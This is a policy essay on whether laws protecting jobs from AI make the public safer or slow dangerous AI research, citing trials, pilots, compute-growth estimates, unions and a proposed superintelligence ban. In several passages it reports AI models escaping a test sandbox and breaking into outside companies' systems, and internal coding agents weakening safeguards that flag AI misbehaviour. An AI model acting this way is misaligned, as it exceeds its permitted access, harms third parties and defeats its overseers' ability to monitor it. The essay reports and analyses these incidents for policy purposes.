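A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that the amount of human involvement matters, as well as whether there is any. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, about 106,000 women had their scans read either this way or with AI assistance. The AI scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists usually read only the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious.

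Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that could be chance. In interim results, the AI had cut the radiologists' reading by 44%.

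This fits the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues, since the trial compared people using AI with people alone, and people using AI usually do better. The trial did not test AI without a radiologist, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

A rule that a radiologist must read every scan would have allowed the better system. Requiring two radiologists would have saved more of their work, but about seven more of every hundred women with cancer would have left screening undiagnosed. Both rules keep a human in the loop, and a legislator who hadn't seen the trial might reasonably think the second one safer.

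### Oversight that loosens: Utah's acne pilot

Utah has instead begun a pilot, in October 2026, that lets AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

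The number of patients the doctor checks limits what the state can learn. If the doctor finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. After 500 patients with no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A reaction that affected one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not go unseen among those 500. That is tolerable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner, which would need a much longer first stage.

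The schedule is also based on the number of patients, which measures how much evidence the state has but not whether the evidence is good. A better version would require the AI to stay below a set error rate before each step, and would restore the earlier checks if the AI exceeded that rate or the company changed the model. Even so, Utah's doctors provide oversight at the start, when it is most useful, and their decisions give the state a record to judge the AI against. The Minneapolis ordinance might have done the same if it had let Waymo remove the monitors after a set number of miles, including a winter's worth, with a low enough crash rate.

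### How to tell when a protective rule also protects the public

A protective rule makes the public safer if the person it requires prevents more harm than she, the delay and the expense cause. The evidence suggests this is most likely when the AI is new to the task, when the person has information the software lacks, and when she has the time and authority to disagree. Supporters' motives don't determine whether a rule improves safety. The Minneapolis drivers wanted to keep their jobs, but their concerns about snow could still have been valid.

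One way to separate the safety arguments from the job arguments is to imagine that the government fully compensated the people whose jobs are at risk. Drivers could then pay their rent, but a stalled car might still block an ambulance. A city could address that risk by, for example, requiring Waymo to keep staff nearby who can move a stuck car within a few minutes, which would be much cheaper than a human monitor in every car.

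A rule that looks only for a person in the seat may not be strictest where the danger is greatest, because it gives less proven systems an easier path. New York made Waymo go through a long approval process to test its cars with a person behind the wheel. In September 2026 Tesla was driving its Cybercabs around the city without a permit, because officials did not count a supervised system as autonomous (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Yet Waymo was the only company whose mileage Teoh and colleagues could use to calculate a crash rate.

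The most direct way to test whether human review makes the public safer is to count how many mistakes the reviewer catches. An insurer or hospital could slip 100 cases with known mistakes into her ordinary work each year. If she catches 80, the review is worth paying for, but if she catches 10, patients would gain more from better software or from giving her fewer cases. Professions and companies have little reason to run this test, because a profession might learn that its members add little and a company might learn that its product makes more mistakes than it had admitted. A legislature that wants a human-in-the-loop rule for safety could require the test in the same law and publish the results.

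## Does protection slow the AI work that could cause the worst harm?

Human-review rules and licences take effect when AI reaches a patient, a passenger or a policyholder. Loss of control, which could hurt far more people than a faulty insurance claims system, can begin earlier, inside the company that trains the model. Some people have still expected protection to slow the development of such models, though nobody designed it to.

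*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, predicted that the US government would respond to AI's threat to professional jobs. Warnings about lorry drivers had had little political effect, but now lawyers, doctors, journalists and academics could watch a machine do part of their own work, and officials, members of Congress and political donors mostly come from the same class of graduates. The forecast listed bans on AI in certain professions, more occupational licensing, child protection rules, liability for companies that make models, and licences for AI development that would favour large firms. It argued that these measures would be badly targeted for safety, but that together they would slow research as well as deployment.

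Several readers disagreed. One argued that AI would benefit nearly everybody, including many people whose jobs it threatened, so no coalition would form to stop it. He added that the United States would fear giving China the lead, and that big technology companies had the money and the social media platforms to get their way. The forecaster replied that technology companies were politically weaker than other industries of their size, and that fear of China might instead lead to a bargain in which the companies did military research and tacitly agreed not to replace lawyers.

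The critic and the forecaster disagreed most about who could greatly slow AI. The critic thought it would take a new federal law, which the House, the Senate, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy could each block. The forecaster thought agencies could stretch their existing powers, as one did when it halted evictions during the pandemic. The Supreme Court ended that eviction ban in August 2021, which shows the limits of this approach.

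So far the forecast has been more accurate about deployment than about research. Clinicians and teachers have won protection, as predicted, though from state legislatures rather than federal agencies. But none of the nine measures counted earlier restricts how a developer trains a model or uses it in its own research.

### The least protected work

Programming and AI research are the kinds of work most closely tied to the risk of people losing control of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this risk might increase if AI systems became able to build their own successors. Programmers and AI researchers have almost no protection, since they lack the licences and unions that have helped other occupations.

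OpenAI has published figures on how much of that work its agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. It cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

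The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year, although OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models. By mid-August the research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

At OpenAI, people still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In September 2026 the company reported that more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively finds that agents still struggle when a project has no well-defined goal. So agents have not replaced AI researchers, but if they do, no existing protection will slow the change.

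A licence doesn't seem to slow the use of AI inside a developer either. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how much text and code OpenAI staff generated with agents in November 2025 and June 2026. The amount rose 56-fold for the median researcher and 13-fold for the legal department.

### Harm before there are customers

Two developers' tests in 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access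 to another organisation's systems.

One of the models was for internal research, and Anthropic did not intend to release it generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models' task in the tests was to break into a practice target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious.

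These incidents show that AI models can be dangerous before they are deployed. They were not full losses of control, since people could still stop the models and the mistaken set-up explains part of what the Claude models did. The same tests would have gone ahead with the same results even if every state had reserved medicine, teaching, driving and insurance for people.

In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A law requiring a human engineer to approve any change an agent makes to a developer's safety systems might have helped. It would save a few programmers' jobs and, unlike most protection, would apply to AI that developers use internally.

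Extending the rule to all of the agents' work would be much harder. If an engineer needed two hours to check a full day's work by an agent, checking 3.1 days' worth would take her more than six hours of every working day. Companies would be tempted to hurry her, as the insurer Cigna reportedly hurried its doctors. A rule covering only safety systems would be feasible, but programmers have no professional body to lobby for it.

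### What lost sales would do

Protection can still slow research indirectly, by reducing what developers earn. Suppose a developer gets 20% of its revenue from health care, law and insurance, and protection halves those sales, cutting its total revenue by 10%. If it then spends 10% less on computing power, its research will reach any given level of computing power later.

The length of the delay depends on how fast computing power is growing. If it multiplies by g every year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. A developer that has lost a fraction c of its computing power has to make up a factor of 1/(1 − c), and the time this takes, in years, is:

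delay = ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)

With a 10% cut and fourfold yearly growth, the delay is 0.105/1.386 = 0.076 years, or about four weeks. Growth may no longer be fourfold, and OpenAI says only that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so the table also gives the delay in weeks for slower and faster growth.

| Cut in computing power | Twofold growth | Fourfold growth | Sixfold growth |
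|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 25% | 22 | 11 | 8 |
| 50% | 52 | 26 | 20 |

Existing protection would probably cut a developer's revenue by much less than 10%. A hospital that must let a nurse decide can still buy software that advises her, and a school can still pay for AI tools. Governments would have to close most of the economy to AI to cut a developer's revenue by half, and even that would delay research by only about six months at fourfold annual growth.

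The formula leaves out investors, who may matter more than customers. Developers pay for much of their computing power with money from people who expect large profits later. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that investors will stop funding developers unless they can show that their products sell. If protection frightened investors, it would lower the growth rate itself, and the delay would lengthen every year. If annual growth fell from fourfold to threefold, a developer would need about 3.8 years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in three, a delay of more than nine months.

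The forecast was probably right that protection slows research, but protecting a few professions would delay it by only days or weeks. For comparison, after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It did so for safety reasons and chose the work it considered risky, whereas a developer that lost revenue could cut whatever it liked, including safety research.

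### Where the computing power goes

Protecting a single task can shift AI work to other tasks, other places or the developer's own research, and this leakage could cancel even this small delay. The shift to the developer's own research matters most for loss of control.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, which it feared might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work measured, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% during the following week, according to the company's records. But the amount devoted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which therefore fell by only about 2%.

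OpenAI concludes that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a developer restricts one kind of work. The example covers one company in one week, and the chips moved between projects already under way. They moved from a model that worried OpenAI to ones that worried it less, so the restriction may well have made the company's research safer.

Protecting jobs would tend to move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a developer uses 60 of every 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research, and new laws reduce customers' use by 10%. That frees six chips. If five of them go to research, research has 45 chips instead of 40 and, by the formula above, reaches any given level about four weeks sooner. The extra research chips last only until lost income leads the developer to buy fewer chips than it otherwise would, but a month gained at first would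 cancel the month lost later.

Leakage between places is easier to see. Waymo has expanded in other cities while drivers have kept it out of Boston and New York. A developer that sells less in one country can sell more in another, and if American developers buy fewer chips, foreign ones may be able to buy more. In the LessWrong forecast, leakage is between sectors, with AI work moving to the military. That would be the worst kind of leakage for safety, because systems that could help fight wars would replace systems that read insurance claims.

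Rules can also divert the attention of people who work on safety. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines an employee trying to get an agency to approve a risk assessment so that her company can launch a model. If the agency worries mainly about lost jobs, the assessment takes her time away from the dangers that matter most. It is unclear how often this happens. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment, as the company classifies it, grew by 77% between January and September 2026. The company attributed this to new staff, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

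### Limits on data centres

Developers need data centres to train large models, so limiting data centre construction would slow research whatever the developers' customers did. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to ban such construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes a successful forecaster who put the bill's chances at "less than zero", and notes that Republicans control Congress and the White House.

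If a ban on data centre construction did pass, it would slow AI work far more than any licence. If construction stopped everywhere for a year, and replacing old chips in existing buildings raised computing power only 1.4-fold instead of fourfold, developers would lose about nine months. An American ban would achieve less, because developers could build abroad. OpenAI, for example, announced in 2025 that it was building a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

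Local opposition has already stopped some data centre projects. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. The township suspended data centre development for six months, and the developer withdrew. Across the country, opponents got more than 25 projects cancelled in 2025, worth over $50 billion in total. About 40% of the projects that met local opposition failed.

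Opponents of data centres have some of the same political advantages as dockworkers, since they live in one place and can fill a meeting hall, but their goals are different. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, though data centres use little of it compared with farms and factories, and others worried about electricity bills or the countryside. Most of these opponents get what they want if the project moves elsewhere. After a developer withdrew plans for a data centre in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north.

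If a cancelled project is rebuilt elsewhere, the developer loses only the time it takes to find another site. If opponents permanently removed 5% of the planned computing power of a developer growing fourfold a year, they would delay it by about two weeks. The temporary bans proposed in 12 states could have a larger effect because they would close many sites at once.

If data centres were scarce, the developer would also still choose how to use the ones it had. It might ration customers' access and keep research going, particularly if it believed a better model would win them back. A limit on the size of training runs would restrict the dangerous work more directly, but it wouldn't help the residents of Howell.

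Copyright is the other form of protection that limits an input to training, and it was the largest topic among parliamentary speeches that called for restricting AI. If courts or legislatures let developers train only on work that is out of copyright or freely licensed, developers would have to rely on older text, purchased data or AI-generated data. That might slow them, but it would also change what the models learn, and nobody knows whether those models would be easier to control. Safety researchers might also lose access to some of the data they need.

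### When a ban ends

A ban on using AI leaves developers free to keep improving it. Sterri and Skjelbred expect such a ban to be temporary at best, because investors could keep funding research while they looked for ways around the ban or tried to turn the public against it. As the models improved, more people would want to use them. When the ban ended, very capable systems would arrive all at once, with less real-world testing than if companies had introduced them gradually. More people would also lose their jobs at the same time.

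If the computing power used to train AI models grew fourfold a year, the models available at the end of a three-year ban on insurers using AI would have been trained with 64 times as much computing power as those available at the start. All insurers would then have to adapt to three years of changes at once, instead of year by year as they could have without the ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred's two claims about investors are in tension. If investors withdraw when products can't be sold, a ban on sales should also slow research. But each claim can be true of a different kind of ban. Investors will keep funding research if they expect a ban to last two years or cover only one profession, because they can still hope to profit. They could stop if they expect a broad ban to last. The overhang is therefore most likely to form behind the narrow, easily repealed rules that legislatures actually pass,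 although a narrow rule also creates only a small overhang.

The usual reply to the overhang argument is that delay gives people time to develop safeguards. Sterri and Skjelbred, whose main proposal is a political strategy for halting AI research, say a halt could give people time to learn how to align and control advanced systems. A deployment ban is less useful, because the models keep improving while safety researchers work. It would help only if safety improved faster than the models did, or if researchers used the time to test the models that the ban was keeping from customers.

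The people affected by deployment can also use the time. Hospitals can decide who will be responsible for an AI's mistakes, and claims clerks can retrain. A legislature could get these benefits without the sudden release by writing the end of the ban into the law and lifting it in stages, as Utah did with its prescribing pilot.

### Learning from use or learning by waiting

In 2023, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman published a model that favours waiting to use a technology until its harms are better understood. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents their result and an argument against it. Its model differs from theirs mainly in how a society finds out that a technology is harmful.

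Suppose a new AI service would bring benefits worth $1 billion a year but has a one-in-three chance of also doing $4 billion of damage a year. The government has two years to consider and doesn't know whether the service would do the damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of harm comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the service. Gans calls this lab learning. If a year of laboratory testing would settle whether the service is safe, the government should wait. It would go without the service for the first year, then have a two-in-three chance of a safe service worth $1 billion, an expected gain of about $667 million. Allowing the service at once would bring an expected loss of $333 million in the first year, reducing the total expected gain to about $333 million.

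In Gans's own model, harm shows up only when people use the service, so the government learns nothing about the risk by waiting. Allowing the service at once still brings the expected $333 million, provided the government can withdraw it as soon as it proves harmful. Under these assumptions, the prospect of learning about harm is a reason to allow the service sooner.

Gans's conclusion changes if adoption can't be reversed. Any damage would then last both years, so full adoption would have an expected loss of $667 million, and the government should keep the service out. If the risk were smaller, say one in five, the best plan with these numbers would be to allow the service in about two-thirds of the market in the first year, then extend it if nothing went wrong. At the same risk, a government that could not learn anything would do best to allow the service everywhere at once. Acemoglu and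 Lensman also find that irreversible harm strengthens the case for delay, and they consider taxes and small supervised trials as ways to slow adoption.

Both papers assume that somebody is trying to learn. A law that reserves a task for people and requires no tests produces neither kind of evidence, so in both models it delays the benefits without any gain. New York could have learned from robotaxis on its streets or from a study of them elsewhere, but the ban alone provides no evidence of either kind.

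Gans wrote mostly about harms like job losses and misinformation, and his argument fits services such as claims systems well. People notice wrongful refusals once there are enough of them, and the insurer can turn the system off. His argument fits loss of control poorly, because the harm might be irreversible and a society can't safely learn about it by letting it happen. Laboratory tests can also supply some of the evidence, as the test incidents of 2026 did. So the argument for waiting is strongest for training and internal use of the most capable models, which protection hardly affects, and weaker for the services that protection keeps out.

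Gans notes that laboratory tests are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A model might behave well in a company's tests and still fail when millions of people use it differently. Companies learn things from deployment that would help them control later models. Under broad protection, they would miss some of that knowledge while continuing to use models internally.

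Requiring firms to keep some of the workers that AI would displace could make faster adoption safer. Gans's case for speed depends on being able to reverse adoption, and an insurer that has dismissed all 180 clerks can't easily do that, since they will have found other work or forgotten the job. If it had to keep 30 of them settling claims by hand, it could restore the old system for its most urgent cases within days and train new staff for the rest. At $50,000 a year each, the 30 clerks would cost $1.5 million of the $9 million that the insurer expected to save annually.

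## Could fear of job losses produce AI safety law?

Protecting jobs does little to slow the research that could lead to a loss of control over AI. Fear of losing jobs might still help to pass a law that slows that research, because many more people worry about their pay than about what an unreleased model does in a laboratory. Sterri and Skjelbred want AI safety advocates to use this fear to win a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. They expect any ban on using AI to be temporary.

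### From layoffs to a research ban

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested in 2025 that preventing small AI accidents might make the public complacent, and that it could be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be hurt for the sake of a ban that might never come. They add that companies could dismiss an accident as a fault they know how to fix. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were strong enough to resist correction, in which case there would be no earlier accident to win support for a ban.

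Mass layoffs, they argue, would be harder to explain away. Layoffs would also bring in people who rarely think about AI safety, such as trade unionists, employers' organisations and the owners of small firms that AI undercuts. The plan works only if displacement is fast and workers organise across borders and direct their anger at AI research as well as the AI in their own workplaces.

The speed of displacement matters because slow displacement gives people time to find other work and governments time to calm them with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for not learning new skills. American employers have blamed AI for the loss of fewer than one job in a thousand this year, so displacement has been slow so far. California's laws on layoff notices and automated dismissals look like the sort of concession that would calm people.

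An international ban would also need political pressure in every country that trains advanced models. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions to coordinate once unemployment rises in many countries, or once workers elsewhere see it coming. There is little sign of such coordination yet. China would have to join any effective ban, and it allows only one union federation, which the Communist Party controls. Chinese workers could frighten their government by protesting, but they could hardly join a campaign by foreign unions.

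The idea that workers will turn against research looks weakest. A research ban won't bring back the jobs of the insurer's 180 clerks in the earlier example, because the system that replaced them already exists. It would help the underwriters in the next office, whose work a later model might do. So a research ban appeals mainly to people who expect to lose their jobs, while those who have already lost them have better reason to ask for money.

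American unions have mostly asked for limits on how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, launched its first AI principles in October 2025. They cover surveillance, unjust layoffs and human oversight of employment decisions, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. In April 2026 its president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI without guardrails reckless, but Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that she and other union leaders mainly wanted workers to come first and get a fair share of the profits. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covered California's new laws, told Understanding AI that he doubted the head of the AFL-CIO would have a clear answer about what she wanted from AI policy.

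### Letting people be hurt

If only a sudden shock will mobilise workers, anything that softens the shock makes mobilisation less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred accept this, and suggest that safety advocates might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and payments such as a basic income. An advocate who followed this suggestion would lobby against wage insurance for the 180 clerks.

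They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious. Their defence is that people generally think a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives proper notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. They consider letting accidents happen to be much worse, and closer to terrorism.

This argument works better for the insurer than for the advocate. The insurer's managers want cheaper claims handling and would be just as pleased if every clerk found a better job the next day, but the advocate needs the clerks to suffer, because their suffering is supposed to produce the ban. The ban would also give up some of the long-run gains that are meant to justify automation.

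Rapid unemployment could also make other disasters more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred mention that more people with skills and nothing to lose might use AI for atrocities, that voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who would not cooperate on a ban, and that rising international tension might increase the risk of nuclear war. They reply that slowing automation is unlikely to be feasible, because it is hard to build a coalition against AI before it clearly threatens workers, and that banning only deployment would end in a sudden release of much stronger systems. California's university lecturers did win a law before almost anyone had tried to replace them, but it was narrow and cost no company much.

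The plan would also be hard to carry out because workers won't trust advocates who did nothing to prevent the layoffs. One group would therefore have to speed up automation while another organised the workers who lost their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that this may not work if the public finds out, and publishing the plan in a journal makes that more likely.

Withholding aid from workers displaced by AI would probably do little to increase demands for a ban, since aid to workers displaced by imports seems to have reduced demands for trade barriers only modestly. If advocates organised displaced workers while also supporting wage insurance, their campaign would lose some urgency, but they would avoid most of the ethical problem and have nothing to hide.

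### Would the backlash come too late?

AI could become dangerous well before it puts many people out of work, because developers can train a model without hospitals or insurers changing how they operate. Sterri and Skjelbred argue instead that widespread automation should come before AI becomes dangerous, because investors will stop funding larger models unless the products sell.

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, when few people had lost their jobs to AI. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, so they don't refute the argument, but they show that dangerous behaviour can come before mass layoffs. Developers can also earn a great deal from AI that helps employees work faster, which would satisfy investors without creating many angry former employees.

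### Three choices for safety advocates

In the early 2025 essay *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht predicted that jobs would dominate the politics of AI, because people notice layoffs and vote on them, and politicians are used to promising to protect work. He thought that other concerns about AI, including safety, would then struggle to get attention. When the White House announced the Stargate data centre project, executives talked about AI transforming science, but reporters repeatedly asked about unemployment.

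Leicht describes three ways for safety advocates to respond, each with its own cost:

| Choice | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with incumbents | Their support could help pass a slowdown | Officials who favour technology stop listening |
| Ally with the industry | Both believe that AI will transform the world, and the industry has influence now | A government elected on anger at AI may reject safety advocates too |
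| Stay out of the fight | Both parties may accept technical advice | Nobody spends political effort on it, and one group that takes sides can discredit the rest |

In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht warns against counting on job losses to produce strong AI regulation. Republicans have presided over the AI boom and cannot easily campaign against it, so he expects them to talk about construction jobs instead. AI threatens young, urban office workers most, and they tend to vote for Democrats. One party might therefore take up the issue while the other treats it as not its concern.

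### The actors and SB 1047

An alliance with incumbents had already been tried in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *SB 1047 was vetoed*, a forum post that quotes the sponsors, lists the unions that supported it, including those representing service employees, food workers, ironworkers and actors (SAG-AFTRA).

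Actors supported SB 1047 for different reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the sponsors, interprets the letter from the actors' union as coming from people who were worried about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs, and who would have backed almost any law against AI. However, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that a separate letter from artists, including the actor Mark Ruffalo, described the bill as "about protecting everyone".

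On 17 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that the actors wanted more than SB 1047, the AI safety bill. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires an estate's consent before anyone copies a dead performer's voice or likeness. The other voids vague contracts that would let a studio use a digital copy in place of a living performer, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. Newsom signed 18 AI bills that month (National Law Review, *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law*, 2024), but he vetoed SB 1047 twelve days after signing the actors' bills. The actors got their protection even though the safety bill failed, but there is no sign of a deal between them and Newsom.

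A year later Newsom did the reverse. He signed SB 53, the weaker law on frontier developers, then vetoed SB 7, the unions' first attempt to limit automated dismissals (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*). The unions got a version of SB 7 in 2026. California has now passed both kinds of law, but separately, and each in a milder form than its supporters first wanted.

### Unions sign a ban on superintelligence

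In March 2026 unions backed a much stronger demand. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed it, as did safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. Individual signers included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

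The document has 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The principles on work are vague. The signers want AI's benefits shared broadly and democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work, but do not ask for guaranteed jobs or income. That vagueness may be why both left and right could sign.

Two months later, safety groups supported a labour letter. More than 40 organisations, including the AFL-CIO and several large unions, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) shows that the signatories included three groups concerned with AI safety, namely Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The letter concerned workplace rights and the states' power to regulate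 AI, and asked for no limits on research. Signing another group's letter requires little sacrifice, so neither document shows whether unions would give up a job guarantee to save a research limit, or whether safety groups would give up a research limit to save a job guarantee.

Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a poll that accompanied the declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the poll asked people to choose between opposing statements, a format that tends to produce clearer majorities than people's everyday opinions would.

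### Sanders's route from jobs to extinction

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in joining concern about job losses with AI safety. In October 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The next month he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed their ban on building data centres. Congress could have lifted it by passing laws on government review of AI products, job displacement and the use of union labour to build data centres (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

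By August Sanders was writing to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to ask them to stop building machines that people cannot control. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, but Sanders used the speech to set out his plans for the new Congress in January.

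This resembles the path that Sterri and Skjelbred hoped for, from fear about jobs to a ban on research, except that the stated reasons changed along the way. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, justifies the bill with that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies. The provisions it lists include prison terms of up to 20 years but nothing about jobs. The supporters quoted in Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, were an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who feared for humanity. Sanders did warn of many millions of lost jobs in the December speech, but Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that his greatest concern was the future of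 humanity.

So the accidents that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne wanted to use happened in time to influence a politician, and nobody had to let them happen. Worry about jobs probably still helped, because it gave Sanders a following on AI before the accidents. His career-long quarrel with billionaires also gave him a reason to listen to people who distrusted AI companies.

He has not yet changed the law. The bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the computing power used for training grew fourfold a year, it would have grown about fivefold in the fourteen months since the jobs report.

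### Strains in the alliance

Some unions want the AI industry to grow. Nurses, professors and flight attendants backed the ban on data centre construction, but the building trades and the electricians' union opposed it because their members would do the building, as Truthout (2026) reports. Shuler also opposed it, while saying that AI needed guardrails. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, replied that short-term union construction work was not worth the loss of many long-term jobs. That is a reasonable argument about workers as a whole, but the electricians who would get the construction work are not the people who would lose their jobs.

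The teachers' union has a different conflict of interest. It signed the declaration in March, but in 2025 it had announced a teacher training centre that would receive $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, says teachers should be in control. Critics within the union told Truthout that its leaders decided without an informed debate among members and focused too much on helping teachers adapt.

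Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many on the left think companies exaggerate what AI can do, whereas safety advocates worry because it is improving so quickly. Safety advocates can find the left alienating as well. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a joint protest in Britain in February 2026 and came away feeling that he had supported a general campaign against big technology companies.

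The two camps have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, so voters who cared about both causes had to choose between them.

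Safety advocates disagree about whether an alliance is worth these problems. Leicht told Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that a broad popular movement might drop extinction risk, the one issue he thinks it should keep. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, answered that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that people who stay out of politics will have no say. A 2025 poll supports both of them. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so advocates would need allies to get it onto the agenda, but those allies would be the first to give it up in a compromise.

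### How a bargain could go wrong

Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 25 want limits on AI research, 30 want to protect jobs, and 45 want neither. Together the first two groups can pass a law that does both, by 55 votes to 45. AI companies would lose far more from research limits than from a jobs rule, such as one requiring insurers to keep some claims staff, so their best move is to support the jobs measure on its own. If that wins over 25 of the 45, the jobs measure passes with 55 votes. The 30 members who wanted it no longer need the votes of those who want research limits, and the limits fail.

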